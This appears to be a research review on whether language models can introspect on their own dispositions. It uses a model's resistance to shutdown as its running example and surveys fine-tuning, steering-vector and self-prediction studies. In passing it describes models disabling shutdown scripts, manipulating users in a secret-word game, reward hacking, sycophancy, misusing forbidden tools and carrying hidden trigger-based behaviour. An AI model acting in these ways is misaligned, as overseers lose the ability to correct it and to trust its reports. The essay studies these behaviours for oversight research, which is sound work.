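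The gap between imagined and real cases should be easier to close for a language model, because a text conversation reaches it as tokens whether or not the events in it are real. An experimenter can put the whole programming job into the prompt, including the shutdown notice, and ask the model to forecast what it would do. But the experimenter might as well then let the model act and observe the result. Forecasts would be most useful for situations too long or complicated to reproduce, which are also the ones a simulation would represent least completely.

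If a model is simulating the imagined case, its forecasts should improve as the description of the case becomes more detailed, and they should change with details that affect this model's behavior but not that of other models. Researchers could also intervene on the model's activations while it considers the case. An intervention that changes its response to the case should also change its forecast.

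### A stored representation of the trait

Training may also leave a model with a representation of a trait, such as "cautious" or "accepts shutdowns", which it can describe without working through a specific case. This representation may help drive the model's behavior, so that the same pattern makes it choose safe options and call itself cautious. Or it may be a separate claim about itself that the model learned from training documents, which could stop matching its behavior. If a developer trains the model to take more risks without changing the self-description, the model will still call itself cautious.

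A learned fact of this kind would be a case of what Morris and Plunkett call causal bypassing. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (Geiping, 2026) describes such a case as a parallel structure that coincides with the reported state.

A model that reads out a stored representation doesn't work through the scenario, so its answer should stay much the same when the experimenter varies the details. To find out whether the representation also drives behaviour, researchers would have to strengthen or remove it and see whether the model's behaviour changes along with its self-report. Some have begun to look for such representations by training dispositions into models.

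A study by Bem and McConnell, which Nisbett and Wilson also describe, shows that someone can report an attitude correctly without knowing where it came from. Students wrote essays against their own opinions, believing they had freely chosen to, and their opinions moved towards what they had written. They reported their new opinions, but when asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave the new opinions again. They may have read out a stored attitude that the essay had revised, or they may equally have thought about the topic again and said what now seemed right.

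### A decision made on the spot

People often answer questions about their minds by thinking about the world. Gareth Evans pointed out in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982) that someone asked whether they believe there will be a third world war considers the same evidence as someone asked whether there will be one. Philosophers call this feature of belief "transparency". Richard Moran applied the idea to intentions in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001). On his view, a person asked what they will do normally answers by deciding what to do and stating that decision.

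Similarly, a model asked about a shutdown can weigh its operator's right to stop the job against the drawbacks of leaving the work unfinished, and conclude that it would comply. This conclusion is a good forecast if it determines what the model later does. A person normally keeps a decision until the time comes to act, but a model's decision usually lasts only as long as the conversation. If the shutdown takes place in another conversation a week later, the forecast comes true only if the same weights lead to the same decision again, under whatever pressures the new situation brings.

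Even people, who do remember their decisions, often fail to carry them out. Moran discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a gambler who has sincerely resolved never to gamble again, then finds at the gaming table that his resolution does not restrain him. His past behaviour would have been a better guide to what he would do. *On the psychology of self-prediction* lists many activities in which people are too optimistic about themselves, including finishing tasks on time, saving money, donating blood and voting.

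Dunning argues that people forecast their own behaviour from their intentions and other people's from the pressures of the situation. In one of his studies, students watched a research assistant spill a box of jigsaw pieces and said how likely they would be to help. They expected being in a group of three to make no difference to them, and put their own chances of helping at about 90% either way. For other students, they predicted a drop from 72% alone to 50% in a group. Actual helping fell by a similar amount, from 50% to 23%.

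To test whether a model is reporting a decision, an experimenter could ask it in many conversations to forecast whether it would accept a shutdown, and include a persuasive argument for accepting in half of them. The experimenter would then stage shutdowns in separate conversations, where the argument can't affect the model's behavior because it doesn't appear. If the argument still changes the forecasts, the model is probably deciding what to do when asked, not detecting a tendency it already has.

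### Which of these routes count as introspection?

An answer from general knowledge does not count as introspection, since the model would have given the same answer if its tendency had been different. An answer from logs fails Lindsey's internality criterion, since the model learns about itself only as a patient does by reading their own medical notes.

Simulation passes if it happens inside the network, because the forecast then depends on the same weights that would produce the conduct, and an outsider could not get the result without running the model. But the model may never represent its own tendency. It may simply respond to the imagined case and put the response into a sentence about itself, much as the stimulated network in Lindsey's "love" example finished a sentence without registering anything. This objection is not decisive, because a model that presents its response as what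 it *would* do has at least separated an imagined situation from the present one. Comșa and Shanahan point out that on some accounts of human introspection, people apply to themselves the same "theory of mind" that they use to understand others, possibly by internally simulating their own likely actions. Internal simulation therefore seems to count as introspection, but only of a response to one case, and the model would have to combine many cases before it could report a rate.

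A model that reports a trait by reading out a stored representation of it is introspecting if that representation drives the model's behavior, or at least changes whenever the behavior changes. Repeating a learned fact about itself is not introspection, even if the fact is true.

A decision is harder to classify because the model may know it in a way that nobody else does, yet it is a momentary state that arose in answering the question. Geiping describes a trained ability he calls proprioception, after the human sense of where one's limbs are, and one of his conditions for it is that the report neither creates nor changes the state it describes. A tendency to accept shutdowns meets this condition because it exists whether or not anyone asks, but a decision made in reply to a question does not. Announcing a decision is therefore not introspection of a disposition, though it may sometimes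 predict what the model does very well.

The philosopher Peter Carruthers would find this standard too high even for people. In *The Opacity of Mind* (2011), he argues that people have no direct access to their beliefs, intentions and other attitudes, and infer them from their own behaviour, circumstances and inner speech with the same abilities they use to interpret other people. If Carruthers is right, people do not introspect their standing attitudes in the strict sense either, and it would be unfair to call models deficient for being unable to. But a developer who asks a model about shutdown usually wants information that an outside observer could not supply just as well. Internal simulation could supply it, and so could a stored representation tied to the model's conduct.

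### The argument from states to dispositions

The injection experiments invite a simple line of thought. Models can sometimes report what is going on inside them, and something inside them must produce their dispositions, so perhaps they can report their dispositions too. The human evidence is a reason for caution. According to Dunning, people do know more than others about their own doubts, anxieties and mixed feelings, which don't show from the outside, and yet they forecast their own public actions no better than their peers do. The argument needs four premises:

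1. The disposition has a compact internal basis, B, such as a single pattern of activations or a small part of the network, which accounts for most of D(a, C).
2. B is active when the model processes the question.
3. The same B drives the model's conduct in the trigger context.
4. The report expresses B, so that a change in B would change the answer to match.

If all four premises hold, the model's answer depends internally on what produces its conduct, and an accurate answer is introspective. But any of the premises could be false. A model might disable a shutdown script in one case because it is determined to finish a task, in another because it has misread the notice, and in a third because a user told it to keep the server running. The first premise would then be false, because the model's resistance would have no single basis. Or the resistance might have a single basis, a strong drive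 to finish tasks, that stays inactive in an empty chat where there is no task. A question about shutdown would activate the concept of shutdown and perhaps the model's picture of a good assistant, but not the drive, so the second premise would be false.

The third premise would fail if the pattern active during the question belonged only to the model's self-description and did not influence its actions. The fourth would fail if B were active but did not reach the answer. A model that has learned to describe itself as harmless might suppress an honest report about resistance, much as post-training leads models to deny injected concepts that they have registered.

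Injection experiments support none of the first three premises for dispositions a model acquired in ordinary training. Lindsey supplied a compact pattern and made sure it was active when he asked the question, and there was no later behavior for the pattern to drive. The experiments give some support to the fourth premise, because they show that a report can depend on an active pattern, though often only on its presence, not its content.

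Blandfort and Pawar's attempt to train models to predict their own behaviour led them to a conjecture that would undermine the first two premises. They contrast a property of one reply, such as the first letter of the model's answer to a certain prompt, with a rate across many contexts. The forward pass that produces the reply also represents the property, so further training can connect a report to it. They suggest that a rate across contexts exists only as the policy in the weights and is "represented in no single forward pass". If so, training could only give the model a fact to look up.

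This is plausible because D(a, C) is defined as an average over all the inputs in C. When the model processes a question q, it computes next-token probabilities given q. None of the terms in the average appears in that computation, and the model has no list of the inputs in C to average over. Blandfort and Pawar present the conjecture as an interpretation of their results and leave open whether introspection on activations could support broader self-descriptions.

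Even if the conjecture is right about the rate, a model might still be able to introspect on the disposition, because the disposition also has a permanent physical basis. Suppose a loaded die lands on six 30% of the time. No single throw contains that frequency, but the off-centre weight is inside the die on every throw, and someone who finds it can tell that the die favours six without throwing it. Likewise, whatever makes a model resist shutdown is in its weights when it answers a question about shutdown, just as it is during a programming job. If the answer could depend on that basis, or on something that reliably goes with it, the model would not need to compute the average. It might not be able to work out the figure of 3%, but it could work out something like "rarely, and mostly near the end of a task".

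This reply shows only that access is possible. A disposition's basis may not affect the activations while the model answers, or it may be so scattered across the network that no summary of it forms. Whether a model has access to a given disposition is therefore an empirical question, and the answer may differ between dispositions.

There is also reason to doubt that such access would develop without special training. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* argues that a model has little use for information about itself when predicting text by other authors, and that the later stages of training offer no clear reward for it either. Lindsey allowed that each kind of self-report may have its own narrow circuit, and the essay gives a reason to expect this. Each of a model's attention heads, which carry information forward from earlier tokens, extracts something specific, so a head that serves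 one kind of self-report may be useless for another. However, Macar and colleagues found that the ability to detect injections arose in training that did not aim at it, so the lack of a direct reward doesn't rule out access to dispositions, though it does make it less likely.

A test of the conjecture would begin in the trigger context. Researchers would look for a pattern that, across many different jobs, makes a model more likely to disable the shutdown script when they strengthen the pattern and less likely when they remove it. They would then ask the model about shutdown in an otherwise empty chat and check whether the pattern is active there. If it is, and if changing it changes the answer in the right direction, all four premises hold for that disposition. If nothing like the pattern appears while the model answers, the model must be getting its answer from somewhere else.

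## Can models describe dispositions that training has given them?

Experimenters can be sure what disposition a model has if they created it themselves. They can train the model to behave in a new way, tell it nothing about the change, and then ask it to describe itself.

Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Tell me about yourself*. They fine-tuned language models (trained them further on a narrow set of examples) to pick the riskier of two options in various made-up scenarios. The examples never labelled an option as risky and never described the model. The researchers then asked the models about themselves in separate conversations. Asked how it would describe its predisposition when deciding between two lotteries, a model answered "Risk-seeking".

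Models trained to pick the safe options described themselves as favouring safety. General knowledge of AI assistants can't explain why the two groups described themselves differently, because it would have led both to the same answer. The training examples also contained no self-descriptions for the models to copy, and the conversation contained no record of their earlier choices. The models were trained only on which options to choose, and their self-descriptions changed to match those choices.

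In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated this experiment and two others devised by Betley and colleagues, using an open model. The other two experiments involved training a model to write insecure code and training a model to play Make Me Say, a game in which the model tries to get an unsuspecting user to say a secret word without using the word itself. The researchers trained each model with an adapter, a small set of added weights, and left the original weights unchanged. They then counted how many of the model's answers about itself fitted its training.

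| Trained behaviour | Example of a question | Answers that fitted |
|---|---|---|
| Risky choices | "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" | 100% |
| Insecure code | "Do you write secure or insecure code?" | 82% |
| Make Me Say ("ring") | "Which word do you want the user to say?" | 72% |
| Make Me Say ("spring") | The same | 68% |

Betley and colleagues left open why the self-descriptions change. The model may base its description on whatever now drives its choices, or the training examples may have separately changed what it does and what it says about itself. Morris and Plunkett (2025) quote this caveat in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* as an early statement of the problem they call causal bypassing.

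### Preferences reported as numbers

A model that says "risk" when asked to choose between "risk" and "safety" has passed a fairly coarse test. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, asked for numbers instead. They made up 100 decision-makers, each with a familiar name and one kind of choice to make. Macbeth was always choosing between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. The options differed in five attributes, and each character had a random weight between −100 and +100 for each attribute. The character preferred the option with the higher score,

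U(o) = ω₁o₁ + ω₂o₂ + … + ω₅o₅,

where oᵢ is the option's value for attribute i after rescaling, and ωᵢ is the character's weight for that attribute. A negative weight means that the character prefers less of it.

Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024, on 50 choices by each character. The models saw the options and the character's choice but never the character's weights. A simplified example with three attributes and invented numbers shows what the researchers compared. Each attribute runs from 0, the lowest value on offer, to 1, the highest.

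| Attribute | Condo A | Condo B | Instilled weight | Revealed weight | Reported weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area | 0.9 | 0.2 | −60 | −50 | 30 |
| Ceiling height | 0.5 | 0.4 | 20 | 10 | −10 |
| Natural light | 0.4 | 0.6 | 80 | 85 | 70 |

The instilled weights are the ones used to generate the training examples. They give condo A a score of (−60 × 0.9) + (20 × 0.5) + (80 × 0.4) = −12 and condo B a score of 44, so Macbeth chooses B. A more typical buyer, with a weight of +60 for floor area, would choose A, because A would score 96 and B would score 68.

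To find the revealed weights, the researchers show the trained model new pairs of condos and use logistic regression to find the weights that best explain its choices. This imaginary model has learned Macbeth's taste well and also takes B, by 45 to −6. The reported weights are the model's answers when asked, in a separate conversation, how heavily it weighs each attribute. Its answer is roughly right for light, but it wrongly gives floor space a positive weight. The reported weights would therefore predict that it takes A, by 50 to 44.

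In this example the revealed weights correlate 0.99 with the instilled ones, so the training worked. The reported weights correlate only 0.55 with the revealed ones, so the model describes the weights it uses much less accurately than it learned the instilled ones. The real models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, described themselves about as well as the model in the example. Their revealed weights correlated 0.84 and 0.87 with the instilled ones, and their reported weights correlated 0.54 and 0.50 with the revealed ones. GPT-4o's reports therefore accounted for about 29% (0.54 squared) of the variation in the weights it was using.

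The fine-tuned models' reports were still far better than guesses. When Plunkett and colleagues put the same questions to the models without the fine-tuning, the answers correlated only 0.10 and −0.01 with the weights the fine-tuned models used. The fine-tuned models also could not have inferred their weights from earlier choices, since each choice and each report was in a separate conversation. Simulating a single decision would not have been enough, because one choice between two condos gives little information about five separate weights.

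The researchers then trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlation between reported and revealed weights rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The highest correlation found for people describing their own choices is about 0.80. Shenoy and colleagues' introspection adapters have a similar aim.

The training also improved the models' reports about 100 new characters whose preferences nobody had instilled. For these characters, the models chose what they predicted each one would like. The correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in GPT-4o-mini. This gain is harder to interpret because, without random weights, common sense could shape both the choices and the reports. The training may only have made the models better at putting common-sense preferences into numbers.

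Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspect. They allow that fine-tuning on choices may have taught the models to give accurate reports as a side effect, a possibility Betley and colleagues also raised.

### One vector for choices and self-descriptions

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) examined what the training changes inside the model by repeating the risk experiment on Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. They trained an adapter on a single layer and recorded the vector it added to the activations at different points in a text. The vectors lay along almost the same line whether the text was a training example or an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar, so the adapter was hardly responding to the text.

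Wang and colleagues then replaced the adapter with a single fixed vector, known as a steering vector, which they trained on the same choices and added just before the model's answer. The model described itself as risky or safe at least as accurately as it had with the adapter. Adding this vector is the same operation as concept injection, except that the vector was learned in training and stays in place across conversations.

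Bozoukov and colleagues reached a similar result by making the adapter as small as possible. An adapter of this type, known as LoRA, changes a layer's weight matrix from W to W + cBA, where c is a constant and A and B are much smaller matrices. At rank 1, the smallest size, A is a single row of numbers and B a single column. For an input x to the layer, the adapter then adds

c(A·x)B.

A·x is a single number, so a rank-1 adapter always adds some multiple of the same vector, B. With a rank-1 adapter on one layer, the model still described itself correctly in 100% of answers about risk and 85% of answers about insecure code. For Make Me Say, accuracy fell to 66% for "ring" and 56% for "spring". A single steering vector did about as well as the rank-1 adapter in every setting.

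These results explain why a report could reflect such a disposition. The disposition has a compact internal basis that drives the model's choices and is also active when someone asks the model about the disposition. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model already had a general representation of risk, which many parts of the network use. On their account, training on risky choices yields a vector that activates this representation, and the parts of the network that produce the model's descriptions of itself respond to the representation too.

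There doesn't seem to be a general vector for self-knowledge. Bozoukov and colleagues trained separate copies of one model on risky choices and insecure code, and the resulting vectors had little in common. Their cosine similarities ranged from −0.27 to 0.19, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. When the researchers removed the part of the risk vectors that overlapped with the code vectors, the model still described its attitude to risk correctly at least 92% of the time. When they used a risk vector for the questions about code, the answers were fitting only about 20% of the time, and when they used a code vector for the questions about risk, about 10%. A model's success at describing one trained disposition is therefore weak evidence that it could describe another.

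### Does training just make a word likelier?

If one vector is enough, perhaps the training only makes the model more likely to say a word such as "risk". The model would then call itself risk-seeking for much the same reason that a model injected with a bread vector mentions bread. Some evidence fits this explanation. Wang and colleagues looked up which words the trained vectors promote most directly. For a model trained on safe choices, the top ten included "cautious", "cautions" and words for reduction in several languages, but also the unrelated word "clarinet". Many of the test questions also ask for a one-word answer, so making one word more likely could be enough to change the answer.

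But a greater tendency to say "risk" would not explain the model's choices, because the options had no labels and the model had to work out from the scenario which was riskier. Bozoukov and colleagues also asked the model to rate its attitude to risk from 0 to 100, and a tendency to say "risk" would not obviously lead it to give a high number. In Make Me Say, the model had to avoid the secret word during the game, yet when the researchers asked about its aim, it could often pick the word from a list or give its dictionary definition. Plunkett and colleagues' results are even harder to explain this way, because their models reported 500 different weights, some positive and some negative.

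The vector seems to represent a concept, not just a word. A more modest deflationary explanation is still possible, in which the training pushes the model towards risk in everything it says and does. It might then describe anybody as risk-seeking, including itself. The results don't exclude this, because all the questions that Bozoukov and colleagues list are about the model. A useful control would be to ask about AI agents in general. If the trained model also began to call them risk-seeking, its self-description would not be specific to itself.

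### Is this the ability that injection revealed?

Because of the steering-vector result, Lindsey suspects that models' awareness of their learned propensities draws partly on mechanisms like those he found by injection. The physical operation is certainly the same.

Detecting an injected concept and reporting a trained disposition are different tasks. In an injection trial, the model has to detect that something is out of place, and Lederman and Mahowald found that it can do this without identifying the injected concept. A model trained on risky choices only has to describe its disposition, for example by reporting that it is risk-seeking. The closest parallel in the injection experiments is naming the concept, which the injected vector can cause directly. If this mechanism is all that self-reports of dispositions share with the injection results, those results give little reason to regard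 the self-reports as introspective.

Researchers could test the comparison more directly by taking a model trained to take risks and resetting its gates, the features that Macar and colleagues found to suppress claims of an injected thought. If the model still called itself risk-seeking, that report would not depend on the mechanism that detects injections.

### Reports can lag behind conduct

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, found that training can change a model's choices long before it changes the model's account of them. They used the method of Plunkett and colleagues to train open models from the Qwen3 family on the choices of 100 characters, and tested the models at intervals. After 1,000 training steps, the weights revealed by the choices of the largest model, which has 32 billion parameters, correlated 0.82 with the instilled weights,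 but the weights it reported correlated only 0.25 with the revealed weights. After 3,000 steps, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report its weights.

Before the fine-tuning, this model's reports were moderately accurate, probably because common sense shaped both its choices and its reports. The training then moved its choices away from common sense, and for a while the model could not describe the new choices well. Its reports came to match them later. In a single run with written reasoning switched on, the reports stayed fairly accurate throughout, perhaps because the model could work out in writing what it couldn't yet state directly.

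Model size greatly affected the reports but had very little effect on the choices. The choices of every Qwen3 model, even the smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, eventually matched the instilled weights with a correlation of about 0.9. Only the largest began to recover accurate reports. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters ended up with negative correlations, so their reports tended to run opposite to their choices. Atkinson and colleagues also trained two models from Google's Gemma-4 family, and again only the larger one, with 31 billion parameters, produced accurate reports. Its reports either improved together with its choices, without a delay, or stayed poor, so the lag is not a general rule.

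Atkinson and colleagues suspect that the accuracy of the reports depends on where in the network the adapter stores the preferences. They removed the adapter's layers in sequence and noted where the model's choices and reports began to lose the instilled preferences. In the checkpoint with accurate reports, this happened five or six layers earlier than in the one with inaccurate reports. If preferences enter the computation too late, the layers that could put them into words may not receive them.

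A second experiment tested this by controlling which layers could learn the preferences. The Qwen3 model with 14 billion weights could not report its preferences accurately when the researchers trained all 40 of its layers. Its reports became markedly more accurate when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20. Training only the later layers gave correlations of about zero or below, so the improvement did not come simply from training fewer weights. This is better evidence than the comparison of checkpoints because the researchers themselves changed where the preferences were learned. They could not explain why preferences move to earlier layers during ordinary training of the larger model.

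The researchers then looked at whether the model uses the same weights to choose and to report. They trained 32 pairs of small adapters, each pair on one new character. In each pair, one adapter was added to the checkpoint with accurate reports and the other to the checkpoint with inaccurate ones. For every adapter, they estimated how much each of its parts contributed to the choices and to the reports. The cosine similarity of these two sets of scores averaged 0.34 for the adapters in the accurate group and 0.08 for those in the inaccurate group. In the accurate group, the choices and the reports both relied most on the 38th layer. In the inaccurate group, the choices relied most on the 49th.

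These scores only estimate cause and effect, so Atkinson and colleagues checked them with an intervention. They kept the parts of an adapter that mattered most for one task, switched off the rest, and tested the other task. The accurate group needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than the inaccurate group to recover the same share of the full adapter's effect.

This is some of the best evidence that conduct and self-description are not always separate effects of the same training. In the models that report accurately, both seem to depend partly on the same weights. But a similarity of 0.34 is far from complete, and the two groups' scores overlap, so the method cannot yet classify an individual model. Across the 100 characters within the early checkpoint, similarity and accuracy correlated only 0.20. The researchers suggest that an adapter with accurate reports but low similarity might be a correct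 confabulator, whose reports are true but do not come from the process they describe.

### A tendency that nobody instilled

Fine-tuning may create the link between conduct and self-description that these experiments detect. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) looked for such a link in four open models, each with about 7 or 8 billion weights, that they had not fine-tuned. They built steering vectors for risk-taking from several sources and applied each one while the model played simple gambling games and, separately, while it filled in questionnaires about itself. In the games, a player turns over cards or pumps up a balloon for a growing reward, and loses by going too far.

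Vectors built from descriptions of a risk-taking or adventurous person changed the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 tests but the choices in none of 40. Vectors built from the model's own choices changed the choices in all 16 tests but had only a weak, inconsistent effect on the questionnaires. Vectors built from instructions to take risks in a particular game affected both, but only 32% of their effect on choices remained once the researchers removed cues such as references to large quantities.

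Kocielnik and colleagues combined a vector that raised risk-taking with one that lowered self-reported risk-taking, or did the reverse. In 69% to 89% of attempts, depending on the model, the model's self-description moved in the opposite direction to its choices. Changing these models' self-reports about risk therefore does not reliably change their behavior, or vice versa.

This seems to conflict with the finding that a vector trained on risky choices also changes the model's self-description. The choice of examples may explain the difference. Wang and colleagues trained their vector on scenarios that had little in common except risk. Kocielnik and colleagues built each choice-based vector from a single game, and these vectors kept only 7% of their effect in the other game. Such a vector may represent a strategy for one game rather than a general taste for risk that the model could describe.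 If this is right, a model can more easily describe a disposition that rests on a concept it also uses in conversation. Kocielnik and colleagues also used small models, and Atkinson and colleagues found accurate reports of instilled preferences mainly in larger ones.

### Simple and recent dispositions

Most of the dispositions in the fine-tuning experiments amount to a single familiar concept or a weighted sum of five attributes. The researchers trained them in with many similar examples and tested the models soon afterwards, when the new preference may have been unusually prominent. A tendency from ordinary training can come from many kinds of examples that encourage conflicting behavior, and later training may have partly masked it.

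The prompt in the experiments with random weights also asked the model to imagine being Macbeth, so it may have learned facts about Macbeth's taste in condos, much as it might learn a historical figure's taste from descriptions of what they bought. Models can put other patterns from their training into words too. Wang and colleagues trained Gemma on distances and directions between "City 12345" and other cities, and it could sometimes identify the city. When they trained it on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function, it could describe the rule. Neither task concerned the model itself, so a model's description of its own trained preferences may be another use of a general ability to summarise what it has learned.

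The results are weakest for dispositions that depend on a trigger. Wang and colleagues trained Gemma to take risks when its input contained a certain trigger and avoid them otherwise. The trained model did this almost perfectly, even on new examples, but when they tested whether it could report having such a trigger, it did worse than the original model. Betley and colleagues had more success with the same test on other models. A tendency to resist shutdown would depend on a trigger in the same way.

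## Does a model predict its own conduct better than an outsider does?

Most of a model's dispositions come from ordinary training, and nobody has a list of them, so a self-report can only be checked against the model's conduct. But a report can match conduct without any introspection. Suppose a model continues number sequences with an even number 80% of the time. As Binder and colleagues point out, a forecaster who always answers "even" will be right 80% of the time without reading the sequences. A test of privileged access therefore needs to compare the model with an outsider who has the same evidence.

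Binder and colleagues trained such outsiders. They fine-tuned a model, M1, to predict its own behaviour from records of what it had done. They then fine-tuned a different model, M2, called the cross-trained model, on the same records. Both models then predicted what M1 would do on new tasks. If M1 relies only on the records, M2 should predict about as well as M1 does, and a more capable M2 should predict better.

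### Predicting one short output

The researchers typically showed the model a prompt, such as the beginning of a Wikipedia sentence, and asked what the second character of its output would be. They also asked whether it would continue a sequence with an even number, or choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. They asked about a property of the output because a model asked for the output itself could ignore the rest of the question and respond to the prompt. They trained each model on 30,000 examples from six datasets and tested it on six others. The properties were the same in training and testing, so a model might learn to predict second characters for Wikipedia sentences and then have to predict them for lists of animals.

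Before this training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. Training raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the new datasets from 32.6% to 49.4%. Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, trained on Llama's records, predicted it correctly 31.8% of the time. In the other direction, Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6% of the time, compared with GPT-4o's 49.4% for itself. Each model predicted itself better than the other did, so a difference in general ability can't explain the advantage. GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples, so more data did not close the gap. The older GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points over the model trained to predict it.

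The models also learned about the probabilities of M1's other answers, although each training example gave only the most likely one. If a model answers "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should predict a 70% chance that the second letter of its answer is "a". On a task of this kind, training Llama on its own records cut the average error in its probabilities from 23.0 to 8.7, while cross-training cut it only to 21.3. The effect was weaker for Llama on other properties.

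In a further experiment, Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and changed its behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 responses by another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These examples contained no questions about GPT-4o's own behaviour. On new prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour more often than the old (35.4% of the time against 21.7%), as grounding requires.

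Binder and colleagues suspect that the models simulate themselves. A model asked for the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount" might first compute "Fuji" internally and then extract the "u". A forward pass may be able to produce one word internally, but probably not a whole story, which fits the models' failures. They did no better than always guessing the most common answer when asked about the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of the main character in their story, or the length of their response. The training also brought no consistent improvement on most other tests of self-knowledge, and did not clearly improve a model's ability to coordinate with copies of itself.

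The self-prediction advantage also disappeared on the task most like a disposition, which was predicting whether a model would change its answer after a follow-up such as "Are you sure?". Llama predicted its own behaviour with 74.5% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%, but GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour with 76.5% accuracy. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports a similar result for two smaller models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, which learned to judge yes-or-no claims about their behaviour. Each model, when trained to predict the other's behaviour, did as well as the other did at predicting its own.

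### Is a model simply its own closest relative?

When two models are trained on different data, one (M2) may fail to predict the other (M1) simply because they are too different. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, therefore asked whether a model has an advantage over an almost identical outsider. They tested 21 open models without fine-tuning them. Some pairs differed only in the random seed used in training, while others came from different developers and differed greatly in size.

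The first experiment concerned grammar. For two sentences that differ only slightly, S₁ and S₂, the researchers measured a model's direct preference as

log P(S₁) − log P(S₂),

where P is the probability the model assigns to the sentence. They also asked the model which sentence was better, or whether each was acceptable, and measured how strongly it favoured one answer over the other. They then compared model A's answers with the direct preferences of A itself and of every other model. A model with privileged access should match its own preferences better than its resemblance to other models would lead one to expect.

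The models showed no advantage in predicting themselves. The more alike two models were, the better one model's answers matched the other's preferences, and a model's answers matched its own preferences no better than this trend predicted. Even within a single model, the correlation between answers and preferences never exceeded 0.25 on the 294 sentence pairs on which the models disagreed. The models usually answered the grammar questions correctly, so they had understood them. A second experiment, which asked which of two words better continues a text, gave the same result, even for nonsense sentences with no correct continuation. Song and colleagues acknowledge that larger, closed models might do better.

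Their experiments also found that models judged their sampling temperature from surface cues. Four models from OpenAI and Google were asked to write a sentence and say whether their temperature was high or low. They nearly always answered "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one, whatever the real setting. In a second study, a model that had just written a sentence judged the temperature no better than a different model that read the same sentence and prompt, and neither did better than chance. This is a hard test, however, because temperature affects how software picks a token after the network has calculated the probabilities, so the forward pass need not contain any information about the setting. Failure to report it is therefore little evidence about whether models can access tendencies stored in their weights.

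The similarity objection matters more for the Binder results. If a near-copy of Llama could predict Llama just as well, Llama's success would come from running nearly the same computation and would not require it to represent itself. Lindsey reads the two sets of findings together in roughly this way. He accepts that models predict themselves better than they predict others, and attributes this to privileged access to their own learned abstractions, but he doesn't think it shows explicit awareness of their own processing. A forecast can be useful to a developer even if the model doesn't represent itself, but the advantage has to extend to behaviour worth forecasting. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

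### Scoring forecasts of a rate

Blandfort and Pawar asked models to predict how often they would behave in a certain way in nine behavioural evaluations. They tested six small or medium-sized models and three larger ones (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro). They ran each larger model both with and without written reasoning, which made twelve entries in total. Each evaluation has several conditions, and the researchers measured how often the model showed the behaviour in each one. In the sycophancy test, for instance, each condition is an exam subject, and the rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer when the user disagrees. The model then predicted its rate for every subject.

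The main score is the correlation, r, between predicted and measured rates. It is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the measurements, 0 if there is no linear relation, and negative if they tend to move in opposite directions. A model that predicts the same rate for every condition scores 0, because it has not distinguished between conditions. Suppose a model's measured rates in four subjects are 10%, 20%, 40% and 50%, and it predicts 0%, 5%, 15% and 20%. The correlation is 1, although the predictions are too low by 20 percentage points on average. Blandfort and Pawar therefore recorded separately how far predictions were too high or too low.

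Even a perfect forecaster would not reach a correlation of 1, because the measured rates contain chance variation. The sycophancy rates are based on only 20 questions per subject. The highest correlation a perfect forecaster could expect, called the noise ceiling, c, is the square root of the share of variation in the measured rates that is real. If 64% of the variation is real, the ceiling is √0.64 = 0.80. Blandfort and Pawar excluded cases where less than half of the variation was real.

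They also had to estimate how much there was for a model to know about itself. If every model gives in more often on law than on geography, a correct forecast requires no knowledge of any particular model. Let r_pool be the correlation between one model's measured rates and the average rates of the other models. The model-specific share is

1 − (r_pool / c)².

With r_pool = 0.60 and c = 0.80, r_pool/c is 0.75 and its square is about 0.56. The other models' behaviour then accounts for about 56% of the real variation, and the remaining 44% is specific to this model. Self-knowledge could add at most this 44%, and possibly less, because a model may have stable peculiarities that it could never report.

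The share was only about 0.04 for exam accuracy, because models find the same subjects hard. It was about 0.10 for reward hacking, here choosing an answer the model believes is wrong because it earns more points. A failure to find self-knowledge there is weak evidence that models lack it. The share was 0.62 for misusing a forbidden tool under pressure, 0.76 for demographic bias, and about 0.97 for breaking an airline's rules when a customer insists.

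### Taking the model out of the question

When the question only described the situation, the models' predictions about themselves had an average correlation of 0.04 with their conduct. Showing a model its measured rates in other conditions raised the correlation to 0.19, but an outside analyst, Claude Sonnet 4, reached 0.28 with the same history. The analyst might be better at reading such histories, so Blandfort and Pawar also had six models read each other's. The models predicted no better from their own histories than from those of other models, with average correlations of 0.24 and 0.25.

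The models predicted their own behaviour best when they saw the exact test items and made a prediction for each one, with an average correlation of 0.24. The researchers also asked the same question about "capable AI agents in general", and compared each model's conduct with the average of what the other models had said about themselves.

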